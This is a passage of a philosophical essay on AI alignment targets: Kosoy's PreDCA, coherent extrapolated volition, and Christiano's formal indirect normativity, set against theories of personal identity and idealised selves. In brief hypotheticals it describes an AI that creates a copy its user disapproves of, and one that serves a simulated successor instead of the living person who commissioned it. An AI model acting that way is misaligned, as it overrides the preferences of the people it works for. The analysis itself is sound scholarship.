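Changes of mind before Monday raise a different problem, because the AI looks for one utility function behind all of Rosa's past behaviour. If she was devout until thirty and has been an atheist since, there may be no simple function that fits both periods. Kosoy treats the single utility function as a starting assumption that may need revision. She also suggests that a person's stages might in effect act as one agent, because stages that reason alike have reason to cooperate. The Russian landowner is a counterexample, since he signed his document to defeat his older self.

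### Whether lock-in matters

Soto thinks the lock-in wouldn't be the crudest kind, because most users would want to leave many decisions to people in the future. He worries more that the AI would also pick up users' biases and the habits of their civilisation. People's behaviour reflects these as well as their values, and he doubts that even a very good theory could reliably separate these from their values. He reads Kosoy as believing that some lock-in is inevitable and that the best response is to understand preferences well enough to choose a good one.

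Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. She agreed with Soto's interpretation that she cares about satisfying her current preferences, which may include a wish for humanity to flourish for a long time, and not about some further potential independent of those preferences. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* justifies the whole design in a similar way. It defines an aligned AI as one that performs best according to the user's own utility function and beliefs, because a rational user would choose to run that AI.

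This is a good answer for Rosa at noon on Monday. If she wants her future self to be free to change course, the AI will take that into account, and if she doesn't, she has lost nothing she cares about. But it assumes that only the person starting the AI has a view of the arrangement that matters. Ten years later, Rosa is living with an AI that is already running, and she objects that nobody asked her. The reply also doesn't address Soto's other worry, since even Rosa on Monday wouldn't want her biases preserved.

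### A person as a program

Kosoy doesn't offer PreDCA as an account of personal identity, so most of what follows about identity is inferred from the design. The design doesn't fit animalism, because Rosa's body matters only as the thing that runs her program. It is closer to a psychological account, but most of those also require a later person's states to be caused in the right way by the earlier person's. Kosoy holds that if one program is an uploaded human being, any program known to be functionally equivalent is one too, which seems to make a person something like one of Walker's types. She also told Filan that an agent of the kind her theory describes sees no difference between a thing and a simulation of it.

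Soto tested this with two programs, one searching for a proof that a mathematical theory contradicts itself and the other for a structure that would show the theory is consistent. At most one search can succeed, so changing the imagined result of either would seem to change the world even if only one were running. He concluded that Kosoy's test picks out programs whose results the world contains information about, whether or not those programs are running. Suppose a program simulates a person who gets an electric shock, and screams, only if a computer finds a contradiction. Running the consistency search alone could reveal whether that person would scream, which raises the question of whether it also brings a screaming person into existence.

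Kosoy answered that it has not, because a person, or a full simulation of one, produces many outputs from moment to moment, and the consistency search supplies only the last bit. This seems right. On her account, matching someone's final answer, or even the treatment decisions that a patient preference predictor tries to match, would fall far short of being that person.

Kosoy also has an unusual account of continuity. When Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would interrupt an agent's existence, she said that the continuity she requires is logical, not physical. An agent's history is a sequence of observations and actions, and it is unbroken if the sequence resumes where it stopped. It would break if somebody ran the agent's program with a memory of doing things it would never have done. Kosoy was describing the AI, but if the same test applied to people, Rosa would survive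 a night's sleep. Ana probably would not survive the illness that destroyed all her memories at fifty, since nothing in the woman who left the hospital continues the earlier sequence.

### What happens to copies

The number of copies running the same program with the same experiences has no meaning in Kosoy's theory. She defended this to Filan with the example of an AI running on two servers in different rooms, which are perhaps two copies. If the servers are moved side by side, and then replaced with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, it is hard to say where two copies become one. An AI built on the theory therefore couldn't raise its score by running eighty identical Rosas, but it might by giving each of them a different room to look at, because copies with different experiences count separately.

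The theory originally had an odder consequence for copying, called the *monotonicity principle*. An AI built on it can want a program to run but never want it not to run. The AI can't rule out that the program is already running in some finer detail of physics it hasn't discovered. Since it plans for the worst case it can't rule out, trying to prevent the program would gain it nothing. Looking back on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called the apparent conflict between this principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

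Suppose Rosa scores the existence of a copy of herself at −10, and the AI has a plan that requires a copy but is otherwise worth 2 points to her. The original theory cannot count the −10, so the AI makes the copy. Kosoy hoped that such cases would make little difference, because the AI would have no strong reason to run programs its user disliked, but here the 2 points give it a reason. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) revises the theory to remove the principle, so that the plan could score −8 and the AI would drop it. Soto had expected any repair to require a theoretical breakthrough.

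An AI that identifies its user by cause can still pick out a single user after fission. If surgeons divide Ana into Bea and Cleo before anyone builds the AI, and Bea then starts it alone, Bea is the user. It doesn't matter which woman is Ana, or whether either is, because the AI looks for the person closest to itself, not the one closest to Ana. If Bea and Cleo start it together, there are two users, and the 2023 version would discard the true account of the world.

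If the operation takes place after Ana has started the AI, the AI goes on serving the utility function she had before the division. It needs no rule for weighting Bea's preferences against Cleo's, since neither woman's new preferences count. How it treats them depends on what Ana wanted for her successors. Ana probably never did anything that showed how she would divide her savings between two successors, but an AI that knew her whole program could work out what she would have said if asked.

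## An idealised version of the person

An AI that works out how Ana would have divided her savings, if someone had asked her, already relies on a hypothetical version of her. Some designs go much further and serve the preferences she would have with more knowledge, more time to think and a better character. Part of their appeal is that they might not have to choose between her preferences at different ages. If Ana at thirty and Ana at seventy disagree only because each lacks something the idealised Ana has, correcting both could bring them to the same answer.

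### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. A friend who knew the diamond was in box B wouldn't think he had helped Fred by handing over box A. Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, says Fred's decision is to take box A but his *volition* is to have box B. *Extrapolation* is working out a person's volition from what is known about them.

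The AI would ask what a person would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be. Thinking faster can change what she wants even when she already has the relevant facts. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but realise after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear would do. The AI would also imagine her growing up further with other people, because people change their minds by talking to each other. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists the changes to a single person as more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge and self-control.

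In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he made up this reason because he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that he will learn that no such beings exist but will want even more to be free of hatred. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

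Telling Fred where the diamond is doesn't change his values, but here the extrapolation has to weaken his hatred. The justification is Fred's own wish to hate nobody, but the hatred is also his and may currently be much stronger. Joe Carlsmith, an American philosopher, questions why a desire about one's own desires should automatically override the desire it is about. Arbital concedes that self-control raises a similar question about which parts of a person should control the others.

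### How far to extrapolate, and from when

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of an extrapolation:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree with it. At medium distance she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas is spread.
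- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If Fred won't want the banana once he has it, but will complain if he doesn't get it, his volition is muddled.

Fred's wish for box B is at short distance, and his rejection of the murder is at medium distance. Yudkowsky also imagines asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of computers, to write the code for a safe AI. Fred would need years of teaching, and slightly different histories would probably lead him to write different AIs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of these later versions of himself. Still, today's Fred would object to an AI covering the solar system with paperclips, even without knowing what a paperclip is.

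Yudkowsky would therefore let a distant self forbid things more easily than demand them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Within two days he had second thoughts about building such rules into the AI's first design, because they might make a bad design too hard to replace.

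His AI would start from the minds of everyone alive when it begins work, and act where their extrapolated volitions agree. "Coherent" in the name refers to this agreement. He rejects starting with each person separately, because people could never rewrite the rules governing how their separate wishes interact. He also worries about infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. If the AI extrapolated only from Margo's present mind, it might conclude that she didn't want to be rescued, in the usual sense of the word. If it extrapolated from the signer's mind twenty years earlier, it could reach the opposite conclusion.

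So for a single user, the designer still has to choose the point in her life from which to take her preferences, unless the choice makes no difference. Suppose Ana at thirty learns how isolated the farmhouse will feel when she can no longer drive, and Ana at seventy remembers properly what she loved about the countryside.

| | Remote farmhouse | City flat |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at thirty | 10 | 4 |
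| Ana at thirty, extrapolated | 5 | 8 |
| Ana at seventy, extrapolated | 3 | 9 |
| Ana at seventy | 2 | 9 |

Both extrapolated stages choose the flat, so the assistant can buy it without deciding how much weight to give each stage. Extrapolation is less likely to help with the Russian landowner, because better information about farming might not reconcile the young man with the older self he wanted to defeat. Arbital's advice about disagreements between people is to act only where they agree. For example, an AI should stop anyone turning people into paperclips but leave people to argue about pizza toppings. That advice doesn't help the wife, because she has to either sign the revocation or refuse.

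### One brain and an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky referred to the procedure that turns a brain into a volition as "something complicated". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define one exactly. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way of finding out what to value instead of a list of values. According to Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a person could define the utility of a world as how good she would judge it to be after reflecting under ideal conditions. Christiano, a computer scientist, replaced "she" and "reflecting" with mathematical objects. His summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), and the discussion beneath it describe roughly these steps:

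1. Scan a person's brain, and define *H* as the mathematical model of a brain that a brute-force search finds to explain the data.
2. Define an environment, *T*, in which *H* can use a computer with unlimited speed and memory.
3. Let *H* reflect for as long as necessary and then output a number.
4. Give the AI the goal of making that number as high as possible.

In *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the simulated person reflects for centuries. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI only needs to reason about how it would turn out. People can already be fairly sure that a decent person wouldn't come to favour torture after long thought, and an AI that reasoned as well as they do could be equally sure. The simulated person could use the unlimited computer to simulate the AI, watch it reason and decide how high a number it deserves, so the number can depend on what the AI does.

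One reader objected that people can draw such conclusions without studying the definition. Suppose the designers gave the AI a scrambled code for the scan instead of the scan, and defined *H* by a search that first unscrambles the code. The goal would be the same, and people would still know that it counted against torture, but an AI that couldn't break the code couldn't derive this. Christiano answered that an AI could use people's understanding of each other, or ask them. The reader doubted that this would work while nobody could define torture for the AI.

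A search that favours simple models might also fail to find a model of the person's brain. Christiano (2011) points out in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will essentially be that description. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to state the laws and starting conditions of the universe and 1,000 more to locate Ana's brain, while a standalone model of her brain takes trillions. The search would return the 11,000-bit version, which would reproduce everything in the scan but wouldn't separate Ana from her surroundings. We therefore couldn't use it to work out what she would do in front of an unlimited computer.

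If the search does find Ana, her values could still drift while she reflects. One reader compared the set-up to kidnapping a man and locking him up for life so that he can decide whether to cure somebody's cancer. The man might go mad, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person could begin by making herself a pleasant place to live, with copies of herself or other people for company. Others thought this freedom added dangers, since she might create an attractive companion and put off the question for ever. Her first few choices could also shape all the later ones, and she would have to keep her own values steady while organising a society of copies. Christiano added that her values could drift in a subtler way, because she would soon realise that she was hypothetical and might then come to think that hypothetical people matter more than she had supposed.

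This last change would be serious if Ana is at all selfish. The simulated woman also wants "that I am comfortable when I am old", but by "I" she means herself. A reader worried that simulated people with selfish values would make the AI serve them instead of the living people it was built for. The scan works like a fission, and the AI takes orders from the successor in the computer. An AI that follows Christiano's definition could fully satisfy the simulated woman's preferences and do nothing for the Ana who paid for the scan.

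*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the scheme leaves the extrapolation to the simulated people. It proposes instead that neuroscientists identify the procedure humans use to make decisions, and that theorists idealise that procedure by its own standards. This would avoid putting simulated people through centuries of loneliness, but it assumes that a person's decision-making already contains clear standards for improving it. Christiano didn't consider his own proposal an adequate solution. He thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

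### Why the idealised self may have no authority

Philosophers had been arguing about idealised selves for decades, because some of them define a person's good in terms of one. On a *full-information account*, what is good for Ana is what she would want if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without mistakes. Connie Rosati, an American philosopher, objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that such a woman might differ so much from Ana that her wants would have no authority over Ana. The argument runs roughly as follows:

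1. Something can be good for Ana only if it has some connection with what she cares about or could care about. That is why these accounts consult her own wants and not a sage's.
2. To be fully informed about the lives open to her, she has to appreciate what each would be like for someone living it.
3. With her present temperament, she can't appreciate some of them. If she has no religious feeling, for instance, a description of a nun's contentment won't give her what the nun has.
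4. The procedure therefore has to change her temperament as well as her beliefs.
5. What the resulting woman wants will depend partly on her new temperament.
6. So the fact that this woman wants something doesn't by itself make it good for Ana.

The argument holds even if the informed woman is numerically the same person as Ana. Ana could remain the same animal throughout the procedure, with unbroken psychological continuity, and still reasonably ask why she should defer to her informed self. Similarly, Alice is still Alice after her assistant soothes her, but her contentment doesn't prove that the soothing was good for her.

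Step 3 applies most strongly to choices between whole ways of life. Fred can learn where the diamond is without changing temperament, and someone choosing between two medicines can learn about them in the same way. But an assistant that serves Ana for fifty years will face some choices between ways of life, and those are the ones people most want help with.

The philosopher David Sobel doubted in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that one mind could hold all the necessary experience. Some lives can be experienced only by someone who doesn't know what certain other lives are like. Someone who has lived in a modern city can't also find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. If the idealised Ana tried the lives in sequence, she would bring memories of earlier lives into later ones. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover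 all the memories at the end. But then she would have to compare a farmer's satisfaction with a banker's from some third point of view, and it is unclear whose that would be.

To show how strange an idealised self could be, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons it can't explain to him, and thinks it would be a terrible mistake to fill the world with happy puppies instead. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the idealising procedure. But a committed altruist who knows that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist needn't take this as a reason to be one now. If there are no facts about value apart from what idealised people want, it is hard to say why Carlsmith's change would be an insight and the altruist's a corruption.

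The order of a person's experiences may also affect what they come to value. Someone who reads the novel and then nurses the dying may end up with different values from someone who does these things in the opposite order, and five such experiences can come in 120 different orders. Carlsmith allows that all these routes might lead to the same values, but sees no guarantee of it. If they don't, "what Ana would want with full information", like "the house Ana would buy if she were rich", may have many answers, depending on what happens along the way.

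### An adviser, a limit or a choice

Peter Railton, an American philosopher, had given full-information accounts a form that avoids some of these problems. *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want if he were about to take the actual Lonnie's place. The answer is clear fluids. It doesn't depend on the informed Lonnie's own tastes, and he may not even be thirsty.

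This is an improvement, because the mind the size of a galaxy may enjoy patterns of light but can know that Ana would not, and advise her to buy the flat. Yet the adviser still judges Ana's life by its own values, so Rosati's objection returns. The adviser may know what would please Ana without caring whether she is pleased. Sobel adds that it might look on Ana's ordinary life as we would look on our own after a severe brain injury, and think that she would be better off dead. The woman who signed Margo's directive took much the same view of Margo.

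A designer could respond by idealising less. The AI might correct Ana's factual mistakes and allow her an extra week of thought, but leave her temperament alone. This would help keep out strange values, but it would also exclude better ones. Yudkowsky recommends similar restraint between people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because humans are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering. He would let an AI go further because he wants the idealisation to include moral growth. He asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so an AI limited to what people would readily accept would have preserved much that now seems appalling.

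Alternatively, Ana could choose the procedure herself. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati proposed that an idealised self's wants count only if the person, thinking calmly and with ordinary information, would care what that self wants. Ana might accept what she would want after ten years of reading and conversation, but not what she would want after taking a drug. Yudkowsky similarly has the AI extrapolate people's wants in the way they wish, and Armstrong's meta-preferences serve part of the same purpose.

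Carlsmith sees several difficulties. Ana may be as torn about procedures as about houses. She may also choose badly, for example by picking a procedure that would lock in her present prejudices before she had learned anything. Letting an idealised Ana choose would require somebody to decide first how to idealise *her*. Her approval of a procedure afterwards would not be enough either, since she might also come to approve of having joined a cult.

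He concludes that a person should treat her possible idealised selves as advisers and accept that the choice between them is hers. Some disagreement among them would then be tolerable. Suppose the AI imagines a hundred routes for Ana. She ends up wanting the farmhouse in 55 of them and the flat in 45, but in 97 she rejects a third home, which is under a flight path. The AI could rule out the third home, describe the best case for each of the other two and let her pick. This fits Yudkowsky's view that it should be easier for a distant self to forbid something than to demand it. But the living Ana picks at either thirty or seventy, so any choice the advisers leave open still depends on which stage of her life does the evaluating.

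### Connectedness to someone who never exists

Parfit's Relation R doesn't explain why an idealised Ana's wishes matter to Ana when a stranger's don't, because it requires the right kind of cause, and Ana doesn't cause anything in the mind of a woman who never exists. (If the AI ran a simulation started from a scan of Ana, the woman would exist, and she would be an ordinary upload.) Carroll and colleagues' privileged reward has a related difficulty, since the user may never reach the state of mind that the designer selects.

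It seems better to compare the actual and idealised women by tracing the imagined history between them than by counting the memories and values they share. Counting measures only resemblance, and a stranger who happened to share Ana's values would score well. Up to the scan, the imagined history is Ana's own. After it, each imagined stage causes the next, so we can ask how closely the woman at the end *would* be connected to the Ana who started, though the answer may differ for each of the hundred routes. Continuity would be too easy to satisfy, as it was for Ines.

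Connectedness also depends on whose traits we divide by. Suppose Ana has 1,000 memories, values and other traits, and her idealised self keeps 950 of them and has 100,000 in all. Ana has mostly survived if we measure the share of her traits that remain, which is 95 per cent. But less than 1 per cent of the idealised self's traits come from her, and the rest might determine what it wants. Learning adds a great deal and need not remove anything, so the share of Ana's traits that remain would hardly reflect the change that worried Rosati.

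Even a high score on both measures wouldn't settle whether Ana should defer. Parfit used Relation R to explain why a person has reason to care what happens to a later being, and an idealised self who never exists has no future for Ana to care about. She needs a reason to take its advice, and she can have one without any connectedness, as when a doctor she has never met tells her that the water is unsafe.

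Connectedness could serve as a limit on idealisation. If the AI ignored any self whose connectedness to Ana fell below 0.9 on either measure, it would ignore the mind the size of a galaxy and keep the Ana who had only learned about the farmhouse. The same limit would be much less useful for Fred. If his character consists of forty traits, removing either his hatred of Steve or his belief that hatred never justifies killing leaves a man whose connectedness to him is 0.975. The limit would therefore allow both men, although the second would go through with the murder.
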